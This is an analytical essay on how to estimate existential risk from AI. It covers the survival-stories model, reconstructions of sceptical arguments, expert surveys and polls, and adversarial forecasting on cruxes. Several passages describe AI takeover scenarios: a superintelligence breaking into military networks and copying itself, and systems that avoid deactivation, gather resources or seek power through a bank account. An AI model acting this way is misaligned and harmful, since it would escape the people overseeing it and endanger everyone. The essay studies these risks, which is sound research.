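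For the alignment fan, an objection that raises the probability of alignment from 50 to 70 per cent lowers the risk from 21.6 to 13 per cent. One that raises the probability of a technical plateau from 10 to 30 per cent lowers the risk only to 16.8 per cent. The same 20-point increase lowers the risk more when it applies to a layer the reader already trusts, because it removes a larger share of that layer's remaining chance of failure.

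Modest disagreements about the layers become large disagreements about the risk. The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to hold as the pessimist does, so the pessimist's risk is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues apply that figure to the chance of survival, which differs only by a factor of about three. They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5 to 25 per cent chance of holding, and they report the resulting risk as 24 to 81 per cent, though the lower figure should be 32. Real opinions vary about as widely as these hypothetical ones. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90 per cent of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, with a median of 5 per cent.

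Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that anyone who disagrees must be very confident in particular survival stories. In their example, a person who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 per cent chance must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 per cent. But a 50 per cent chance for each of alignment and oversight is enough to reach that 75 per cent. Humanity needs only one of the four layers to hold, so a 53 per cent chance for each brings the risk below 5 per cent. All four layers can therefore face serious difficulties while survival remains very likely.

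Undercutting objections can have weights too. If Svarc's reply raises a reader's estimate of the chance of alignment from 40 per cent back up to 60, it reduces that reader's estimate of the risk by a third, even though the reply isn't itself a survival story. How much the reply should change the reader's estimate still depends on how good the objection is, which the arithmetic can't determine.

### Layers that fail together

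Because each probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed, the formula is correct even if the layers depend on one another. Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the stories "structurally independent", but later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. People may still put the wrong numbers into the formula. For example, someone who thinks oversight generally has a 50 per cent chance of working may use that figure, forgetting that the formula needs the chance of it working in a world full of misaligned AI.

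*What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) shows how much this could matter. People will probably use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, which works only if the supervisors are aligned. If half of the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned supervisors, oversight has only a 25 per cent chance of succeeding once alignment has failed, and the risk rises from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is a half.) If there are instead three equally likely kinds of oversight, one that depends on aligned supervisors, one that depends on a ban and one that depends on neither, the risk is 10.4 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, since dividing oversight differently would change them.

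Attempts to create one layer can also weaken another. Grossi imagines a warning that leads governments to cut AI research, but somebody builds a powerful system anyway, and the tools for controlling it are out of date. Suppose an argument for a ban raises the second layer's chance of working from 50 to 70 per cent, but a failed ban would reduce that of oversight from 50 to 30. The risk falls from 6.25 to 5.25 per cent, whereas it would fall to 3.75 if oversight stayed at 50. A cataloguer should therefore record every layer an objection affects, including any it weakens.

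How an analyst divides the problem can matter even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four different probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that it is badly aligned, and that it can't be corrected even if it is well aligned. In this model, humanity is safe after a takeover only if the AI is both aligned and correctable, whereas in Cappelen and colleagues' Swiss cheese model either alignment or oversight is enough. Setting all four probabilities at 50 per cent gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 18.75 per cent, three times the Swiss cheese figure. Raising the chance of good alignment to 70 per cent lowers the risk only to 16.25 per cent. The same objection therefore cuts the risk by 13 per cent in this model and 40 per cent in the Swiss cheese model, so a published weight is of little use without the model that produced it.

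### Objections that fit no premise

Cappelen and colleagues found a few survival stories hard to place. In these stories, God or aliens intervene, people merge with AI systems, or several misaligned systems hold one another in check. They filed the last under oversight. Dung objected in a commentary on their work that humans might not be overseeing anything in such a world. No single system could destroy humanity because the others would stop it, much as no single person could do so today.

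Dung argues that a list of survival stories overestimates the risk if it omits a way to survive, because the method counts that outcome as destruction. Traditional arguments, which list what must happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, underestimate the risk because they omit other routes to catastrophe. Dung therefore recommends using survival stories for an upper bound and traditional arguments for a lower one. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. For example, a reader might give the premises of the core argument probabilities that multiply to 27 per cent, but also give each of the four layers a 50 per cent chance of failing, which implies a risk of about 6 per cent. These estimates contradict each other if both calculations use the same definition of catastrophe.

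Cappelen and colleagues accepted the point about bounds and were happy to add a fifth story, but they doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. They compared their list to the reasons a friend might miss a party. Illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter cover most cases, and it would be odd if the real reason were something else. The comparison is weaker than it looks because it relies on our experience of people missing parties, and we have no such experience of civilisations meeting extremely powerful AI.

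Adding a category for "other survival stories" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows what probability to give it. Grossi points out that giving it 50 per cent halves the risk to 3.125 per cent, while adding four unknown stories at 50 per cent each would reduce the risk to 0.39 per cent.

An objection can have a large weight even if, like the comparison with corporations, it doesn't identify the faulty step. Suppose each of the four layers is equally likely to be good, with a 10 per cent chance of failing, or bad, with a 90 per cent chance, and that the layers are independent. The average risk that all four fail is 6.25 per cent, and about two-thirds of it comes from the one combination in 16 in which every layer is bad. An objection showing that at least one layer must be good would rule out that combination and reduce the average to 2.3 per cent, without identifying which one is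 good. Bates gives a related warning in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when people multiply very uncertain probabilities.

Other critics reject the model itself. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated risk is conditional on the argument behind the calculation being sound. A reader who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the Swiss cheese model is badly flawed has to estimate the risk in that case separately. If that estimate is 1 per cent, the overall risk is 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 1, or 5.2 per cent. If it is 20 per cent, the overall risk is 9 per cent. Finding a flaw in the model can therefore raise the estimated risk as well as lower it.

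Vredenburgh suggests that the risk might be higher because ordinary AI systems used throughout government, finance and the military could gradually make society fragile, as years of deregulation did to banks before the financial crisis, and a shock could then cause a collapse. A technical plateau might not prevent this. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AI systems can cause extinction over several centuries, they already count as extremely powerful. This lets them keep their list as it is but makes a technical plateau harder to defend, because a critic can no longer establish one just by showing that AI will never be much cleverer than people.

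### Who has to explain what

Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity survives partly because the question "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics". Critics of a traditional argument can call each step speculative and stop there. If they have to describe how humanity survives, they reveal their own assumptions, some of which are also speculative.

It is fair to demand a survival story from someone who is confident of survival, but many critics claim only that nobody has shown the risk to be high. They don't need such a story, just as a juror who doubts the prosecution's case doesn't need to name another culprit. Dung thinks neither side should be confident without strong arguments.

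*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a low bar for taking up warnings of very great harm. A small chance of catastrophe may well justify an investigation, but high stakes don't make the catastrophe more likely. Cataloguers can avoid favouring one side by asking both which premise each objection weakens and which survival story, if any, it makes more likely.

### Three arguments from the media

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed three arguments that critics were making in public. They thought that newspapers and blogs had covered scepticism about AI risk widely while academics had rarely examined it, so they wrote out each argument as premises and a conclusion before judging it. They chose the three they "believe to be the most popular and frequently cited or implied", but reported no search or count to support this choice.

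The one they call the checkpoints argument includes the off-switch objection. In paraphrase, their full reconstruction is:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include people building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, developing a fully automated economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
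3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making appropriate decisions at these points.

Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligent AI could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the decision whether to build it is more promising, but people might not recognise a dangerous system in advance, and competing companies might not agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for in 2023.

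Writing the argument out reveals a gap that they don't discuss. It concludes that people *can* prevent the threat, which is compatible with the prediction that AI *will* destroy humanity. To contradict the prediction, a critic needs to add the premise that people will use at least one of their opportunities. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came closer to supplying this premise when he asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off.

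The reconstruction also shows how to weigh the argument. The first checkpoint is a cultural plateau, and the other four belong mostly under oversight. If each of the five had an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous AI, the risk would be about 3 per cent. But Swoboda and colleagues think the last four fail for the same reason, that a superintelligence could outwit people. If those four succeed or fail together, there are in effect only two checkpoints, and the risk is 25 per cent. A critic could answer that this assumes intelligence brings that much power, which is part of what the critic doubts.

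The other two arguments don't deny either premise of the case for AI risk. According to the distraction argument, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI is doing now in three ways: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns companies and politicians towards future problems. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They judge the argument largely unsupported. California's governor, for instance, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

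According to the argument from human frailty, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as greed and carelessness. Since people have other reasons to reduce those failings, the argument goes, there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers might have to study takeover to learn which failings matter most. They also suspect that the first claim is either false or trivial, since anyone who tries hard enough can trace every technological disaster to some human failing. They accept that reducing these failings would reduce many serious risks, but not that this makes research on takeover unnecessary.

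Someone could believe that AI will probably destroy humanity and still accept the distraction argument, so it has no weight in the Swiss cheese model. A speaker should still prepare for it, and a catalogue could list it separately as an objection to how people talk about AI risk or spend money on it.

Reconstruction takes several pages per argument, but it lets critics dispute a particular line instead of a general impression. It can also produce an argument that nobody has made. Swoboda and colleagues say they aren't attributing their premises to any particular critic, and the checkpoints argument combines points from Schmidt, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Noema essay.

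Swoboda and colleagues chose arguments by prominence, and none of the three they chose supports a technical plateau or alignment, two of the four survival stories. Yet their introduction quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a well-known critic, doubting in a major newspaper that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. They never reconstruct this objection about alignment. A team with time for only four reconstructions could choose the strongest objection under each survival story, and Mitchell's would be a reasonable candidate for the alignment story.

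## A survey of 111 AI experts on nine statements

The arithmetic of survival stories shows how much the risk would fall if an objection succeeded, but somebody still has to judge how good the objection is. Experts are the obvious people to ask. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 of them how far they agreed with nine statements drawn from objections to arguments for AI risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

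### From 42 transcripts to nine statements

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, one of the conferences Gates had recruited from, and the rest included about 100 PhD students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers who answered came from ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge that funded the survey. Every respondent had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year.

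To choose the statements, Field had the language model Claude extract the main objections from 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews. Field then kept the top nine and reworded them so that people could rate their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The paper doesn't mention a second coder or report how often each objection came up. Language models are much less reliable at coding people's reasons than at simpler tasks, so another coder might have chosen a different nine.

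These are the statements, slightly shortened, with the share of respondents who agreed:

1. AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about: 42 per cent.
2. Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about: 57 per cent.
3. Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI: 27 per cent.
4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives: 37 per cent.
5. Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated: 43 per cent.
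6. We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly: 35 per cent.
7. Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs: 51 per cent.
8. Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time: 17 per cent.
9. Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks: 77 per cent.

Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, a stricter definition than Gates's.

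Five of the nine statements (1, 4, 5, 6 and 8) are worded as objections, and only two of those deny a premise of the core argument. Statement 4 denies step 1, that people will build AI systems that are agents, and statement 6 is the off-switch objection to step 3. Statements 1 and 8 are about priorities, since the core argument doesn't give a date or recommend any research. Statement 5 rejects the conclusion without giving a reason, so it has the same fault as "safety by default".

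Field counts the 77 per cent who agreed with statement 9 as a consensus. But if the same people rated both statements, at least 20 per cent of them also agreed that the risks are overstated. They needn't have contradicted themselves, since somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent could call Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 per cent, which Field mentions, overstated and still want researchers to be concerned.

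These figures are probably out of date. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Field's question about the pace of development was different, so we can't compare the two surveys to measure how much opinion has changed. Statement 1 is the most likely to have lost support, now that AI has resolved many prominent problems in mathematics.

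### Tools and agents

People who agreed that AIs will be tools also tended to agree that the risks are overstated and that people can turn AIs off, a set of beliefs Field calls "AI as a controllable tool". People who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation tended to think researchers should be concerned, a view Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Answers also varied with how soon people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave the off-switch statement an average rating of 3.4, and those who never wanted it gave it 1.8.

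Field's diagram connects any two of these beliefs whose correlation is at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Many experts could therefore hold some beliefs from each set, and the diagram is not evidence of two separate camps.

Statements 4 and 6 are connected, so their catalogue entries need a cross-reference. A system with no goals has no reason to resist being switched off, so anyone who believes the tool objection has a reason to believe the off-switch objection too. Evidence that AI systems pursue goals would weaken both objections.

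Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Gates's argument about instrumental incentives. That is the share who knew the term fairly well or well, and 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.

Respondents who knew AI safety terms were less sceptical of AI risk. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

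That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which leaves about 95 per cent of the variation unexplained. The safety researchers also account for part of the gap on statement 6, about the off switch, between people who knew the term "scalable oversight" and people who didn't. About 26 people said they knew it well or fairly well, and about four of them agreed with the statement. If seven of the 26 were safety researchers, none of whom agreed, then about 21 per cent of the other 19 agreed, which is still only half the figure for people who didn't know the term.

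Knowing a term is also different from knowing the argument behind it. Half the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, although most knew little or nothing about the phrase "instrumental convergence". Many AI researchers, in turn, attribute concern about AI risk to ignorance. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of the 671 who answered a question about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55 per cent attributed those concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

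If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, teaching people the argument should make them less sceptical. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and none of the passages had a statistically significant effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per passage, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

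A longer event did change some minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people, taken before and after an evening at Harvard. Soares presented the argument from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

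The newcomers' response fits Field's explanation. But before the talk, people who knew the subject gave no higher estimates than people who didn't, contrary to Field's explanation. Neither result is strong evidence, because people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the median guest arrived thinking catastrophe was about as likely as not.

### What "taken seriously by experts" can mean

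An objection can be serious because many experts endorse it, because those who reject it find it hard to answer, or because people who know the argument well still hold the objection.

An objection's popularity and strength can easily differ. Thousands of engineers might endorse an objection that everyone abandons after reading the standard reply, while one with almost no supporters might be the one that most worries people who accept the core argument.

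Field's survey measures endorsement directly. It also gives some evidence about whether people still endorse objections once they know the argument, because it reports results separately for safety researchers and other respondents, and for people who know the terms and people who don't. It doesn't measure how strong opponents think an objection is. A safety researcher who strongly disagrees with statement 4 would give the same answer whether they considered it the best objection or a silly one.

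Grace and colleagues came closer to measuring strength, though of an argument rather than an objection. They summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, that an advanced AI will give people what they literally asked for even if they wanted something else. They asked separately whether it identifies an important problem, how hard the problem is, and how valuable it is to work on today. Fifty-four per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

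Asking the experts only whether they agreed with each statement would have missed that combination of answers. Researchers could use the same method for objections by asking people who accept the core argument how big a problem each objection would be if it were right, and how hard it is to answer.

### The order changes with the group

Ranking the five objections by average agreement gives one order for all respondents and another for the safety researchers.

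| Objection | Mean, everyone | Rank | Mean, safety researchers | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Risks are overstated | 3.13 | 1 | 1.57 | 4 |
| 4. AIs will be tools without goals | 3.06 | 2 | 2.57 | 1 |
| 1. AGI is too far away | 2.98 | 3 | 1.86 | 3 |
| 6. We can always turn AIs off | 2.76 | 4 | 1.29 | 5 |
| 8. Safety work wastes time | 2.17 | 5 | 2.14 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. With *d* standing for the difference between an objection's two ranks and *n* for the number of objections, the formula is:

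rank correlation = 1 − (6 × the sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The differences here are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 20. The correlation is therefore 1 − 120/120 = 0. If a catalogue ranked these objections by general endorsement, readers could not use that order to predict how the objections rank among safety researchers.

Two of the changes in rank are less interesting than they look. "Safety work wastes time" climbs from last place to second among safety researchers, but only because they agree much less with three of the other statements. Their average for it is about the same as everyone else's. "Risks are overstated" falls from first to fourth, but few people take up safety research if they think the risks are exaggerated. Leaving that statement out and ranking the other four raises the correlation to 0.4.

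The choice of statements also affects the ranking. Disagreement with statement 3, that existing paradigms can produce AGI, is also a kind of objection, and several of Gates's interviewees raised it. Reversing the scale gives this objection an average of 3.46 among all respondents, higher than any of the five objections, and 2.43 among the safety researchers, second only to the tool objection. An objection that ranks high in both groups is worth a cataloguer's attention, although the reversed averages are only approximate because people don't always answer a reversed statement in exactly the opposite way.

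The change in average is more informative than the change in rank. The average for the off-switch objection is 1.47 points lower among the safety researchers than in the whole sample, while the average for the tool objection is only 0.49 points lower. Someone preparing to debate the core argument with well-informed people would do better to spend more time on whether AI systems will have goals than on whether people can switch them off.

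### Seven safety researchers

All these comparisons depend on a very small group. Field reports that 9.3 per cent of respondents were safety researchers, which would be about ten people out of 111. But an average of ten whole-number ratings can have only one decimal place, so ten people could not have produced an average of 1.86. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, rounded to two decimal places (1.86 is 13/7 and 2.57 is 18/7), so almost certainly seven people gave these ratings.

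The career shares show the same problem. Field gives them as 66.3 per cent academics, 16.3 per cent industry, 9.3 per cent safety researchers and 8.1 per cent others. No whole number of people out of 111 gives 66.3 per cent, because 73 people would be 65.8 per cent and 74 would be 66.7. All four shares fit a total of 86, with 57, 14, 8 and 7 people in the groups. The career question probably came near the end, after about a fifth of the respondents had left, and one of the eight safety researchers probably didn't rate the statements. The industry averages are all multiples of one fourteenth, which fits the count of 14.

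The published averages give a rank correlation of zero, but with only seven safety researchers, one changed answer can change the ranking. Their ratings of the five objections total 18, 15, 13, 11 and 9. If one person had rated the off-switch statement 4 instead of 1, that statement would have overtaken "risks are overstated" and the correlation would have been −0.3. If one person had rated "AGI is too far away" three points higher, the correlation would have been 0.2. Another seven safety researchers would probably have produced a different figure.

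The result for the off-switch statement is more reliable. If all seven people had strongly disagreed with it, their answers would have totalled 7. The actual total was 9, so at least five of them strongly disagreed and none agreed. A larger sample would probably include a few safety researchers who trust the off switch, but it is hard to believe that a third of safety researchers do, as a third of the whole sample did.

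Most of the seven also went through the same fellowship, where they may have read the same papers and discussed the same replies, so they count as fewer than seven independent opinions.

### Who counts as an expert

The case for giving more weight to safety researchers is that they know the argument for AI risk. Someone who designs image classifiers may never have had a reason to ask whether an AI would resist being shut down. Field quotes Yampolskiy's comparison with software developers, who aren't necessarily experts on cybersecurity. People who have heard a good reply to an objection can better judge the objection.

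One objection to treating expert opinion as evidence of AI risk is that people who accept the argument are more likely to study it, since few researchers spend years on a danger they consider imaginary. Similarly, a poll of theologians would find more belief in God than a poll of physicists, but the difference would not measure the evidence for God. *Big Picture AI Safety* acknowledges this selection bias, because everyone interviewed for it was already at least somewhat persuaded that AI poses an existential risk.

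Selection can produce a large gap even if studying the argument changes nobody's mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 machine learning researchers are worried about AI, and that half of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others study the argument. Then 150 worried and 70 unworried researchers have studied it, so 68 per cent of those who studied it are worried, compared with 19 per cent of the 780 who didn't. A survey would find a strong link between knowledge and concern, even though teaching the argument to the other 780 would change nobody's mind.

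Real data show a smaller gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, while those who had thought little about them gave 5 per cent. They said the association could reflect better predictions or the selection effect.

The paper also reports a much bigger gap in one table, where 71 per cent of the people who had thought a lot, but 34 per cent of those who had thought little, gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance. Another table shows a median of 5 per cent for both groups for the same outcome. At least one of the tables must be wrong, because a group in which 71 per cent answered above 10 per cent can't have a median of 5 per cent.

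A survey can also miss critics who decline to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions that Grace and colleagues sent him and declined to answer. He thought many of them were written from the existential-risk point of view. A catalogue needs the objections of informed critics like Dietterich, but the survey didn't record his.

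It seems best to choose experts by how well they know the arguments rather than by their job. A surveyor could ask each person to state the strongest reply to an objection before rating the objection, and have a sceptic and a believer mark the replies without seeing the ratings. People who passed would count as informed whatever they concluded. The surveyor should also invite published critics by name, since a random sample of conference authors will contain very few of them. The selection effect would remain, because believers would still be more likely to have learned the replies, but belief itself would no longer count as a qualification.

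### Polls on ten arguments

AI Impacts asked its readers to vote on whether each of its ten arguments for AI risk was compelling. In the discussion on LessWrong, one reader was surprised that the argument from expert opinion came last. Another replied that researchers who build machine learning systems have no special skill at predicting future discoveries, and a third said that experts' opinions are useful mainly to people who don't know the subject.

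The group then tested the arguments on the American public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls in which about 570 people estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent did not change them.

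The pollsters also included a control passage. They presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a great deal to music. It ranked third for how compelling people found it but third from bottom for how much it raised their estimates, so changes in estimates may be a slightly better measure than the ratings. Field's survey had a control passage but no control objection. Adding an irrelevant objection, such as that AI uses a lot of electricity, would show how much agreement any objection gets just for being on the list.

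In the first poll, printing counterarguments under each argument seemed to lower people's estimates. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. If both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven among the 28 who changed their estimates would occur about one time in 80. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose overall. The counterarguments may have been good, but people may also take the mere presence of a counterargument as a sign that the case is weak. One commenter suggested printing a response after each counterargument, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

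The argument from expert opinion also did worst at raising the public's estimates. A commenter plausibly suggested that people moved towards the figure they read. The argument cites experts' estimates of up to about 5 per cent, while the public's median estimate had started at 11 per cent. Learning that experts are less worried than you are is a reason to become less worried, so the argument may have persuaded people that the risk was lower than they had thought.

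The answers also depended on the response format. People who clicked on a range gave lower estimates than people who typed a number or moved a slider, possibly because buttons for "under 1 per cent" made low answers seem acceptable. AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy", and the results are more useful for improving survey design than for ranking.

### Probabilities or likelihood ratios

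Readers of the ten arguments also disagreed about what a poll should ask. One complained that "compelling" didn't distinguish arguments that catastrophe is possible from arguments that it is likely. This reader had judged whether each argument showed that catastrophe is likely, and often voted no.

On LessWrong, another reader proposed asking what probability of catastrophe each argument would justify if it were the only one a person had seen. Someone replied that the answers should at least be given as odds, because the same evidence changes people's probabilities by different amounts depending on where they start. That suggests asking for a likelihood ratio, the number by which an argument multiplies the odds. The reader who made the original proposal disliked this idea because the ten arguments overlap, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied together. The person who suggested odds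 suspected most people would find odds too hard to give as well.

Likelihood ratios have a clear advantage for ranking objections because they separate an objection's strength from a person's initial estimate of the risk. Suppose Ana thinks catastrophe has an 80 per cent chance, Ben thinks it has a 10 per cent chance, and both believe that a certain objection halves the odds. Ana's odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which is 67 per cent. Ben's fall from 1:9 to 1:18, or about 5 per cent. A poll that asked for probabilities would record 67 and 5 per cent, which would suggest that they disagree about the objection, even though they differ only in their initial estimates.

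The worry about overlap is correct, but asking for probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. If Ana says that either of two objections alone would bring her down to 67 per cent, both together might bring her to 50 per cent or leave her at 67, depending on whether the second adds anything to the first. We can't tell which from her answer to either question. Researchers could find out by asking about pairs of objections, such as how much further the off switch would lower Ana's estimate once she has accepted that AIs will be tools without goals.

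## Sceptics and concerned forecasters looking for cruxes

Surveys record what experts think of an objection, but not what would make them drop it. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people predict events, brought together sceptics of AI risk and people concerned about it to find out. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) gave the full results, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) followed in the journal Risk Analysis.

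The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would persuade each of them. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the conclusion. They preferred questions that would be answered by 2030.

Each side had 11 people. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and all 11 had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent in an earlier tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had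 a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

The forecasters were predicting a narrower outcome than the one in the core argument's conclusion. They defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. The definition wouldn't cover a future controlled by AI systems in which billions of people lived on, prosperous but powerless.

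The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, but some sceptics lowered their estimates and the group's mean fell slightly. The concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how politicians and the public had responded to AI that spring, which they could have learned about from the news.

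Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why so few participants changed their minds. Afterwards, they wrote down the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' versions mostly matched. The sceptics' own arguments fell into six kinds, but the concerned group's summary covered only four. It left out the arguments that 2100 is too soon and that nobody has good evidence that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people. The second omission may matter, because Rosenberg and colleagues think disagreement about AI systems' goals explains much of the gap.

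### From an objection to a dated question

The objection "We can always turn it off" has no deadline, so no event can conclusively prove it wrong. To turn it into a forecast, somebody has to choose a date, a judge and an event that would count against it. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The staff turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions that people spent about an hour on.

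One of the four comes close to the off-switch objection. It concerns METR, an organisation (then called ARC Evals) that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar project would conclude by December 31, 2030 that the most advanced models could do three things:

- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help
- acquire the resources they need
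- avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild", outside a controlled environment.

Evaluators have to demonstrate the abilities in real conditions or close simulations. If evaluators disagree, a panel works out what most of them believe.

A question this precise no longer quite matches the objection, because it is about what evaluators will report rather than what people can do. One concerned participant, under the alias Ume, doubted that anyone would dare to test a powerful model in open enough conditions, in which case a "no" would be little evidence about the off switch. Blake, a sceptic, worried instead that evaluators might press a model into behaviour it would never show unprompted, so a "yes" might be little evidence either.

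A moderator offered Blake a different event, in which an AI system asked to do something harmless, such as making a dinner reservation, tries to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Blake found this only somewhat useful as a crux, because Blake already thought such behaviour plausible and a limited scare might even reduce the risk by alerting people. So even an event that plainly contradicts an objection may barely change the objector's estimate of the risk.

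Participants also forecast whether developers would try to disable a system that had sought power, for instance by taking over a bank account, and had cost at least $10 million. The median estimates of catastrophe were higher if this happened, at 30 per cent against 18 per cent for the concerned group and 0.20 per cent against 0.12 per cent for the sceptics. Most participants seem to have treated each event as a clue to what the world would be like by 2030, and a world in which developers need to disable such a system is more worrying, even if the attempt itself might be reassuring. A cataloguer who asks for such forecasts should say whether people are to judge the event's own effects or everything it would reveal.

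As of December 2026, the question about METR has four years left. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) is the most relevant recent evidence. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That is hard to reconcile with a finding that the models could already do all three things, but it gives no assurance about later models released before 2031.

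### Value of information

For each event, participants gave the probability of catastrophe, the probability of the event, and the probability of catastrophe if the event happened. These three numbers determine a fourth:

P(catastrophe if no event) = (P(catastrophe) − P(event) × P(catastrophe if event)) ÷ (1 − P(event))

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25 per cent and has found an event with a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2 per cent. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.062) ÷ 0.8, or 29.7 per cent. The first change is 18.8 points and the second is 4.7, so the average shift is:

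0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 points

Each outcome always contributes the same amount, here about 3.8 points, because a person's expected future estimate has to equal the present one. Anyone who expects to be more worried later, on average, ought to be more worried now. One sceptic realised this during the project, after guessing that there was a 50 per cent chance of changing their forecast within seven years and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They concluded that their forecast was too low and raised it tenfold.

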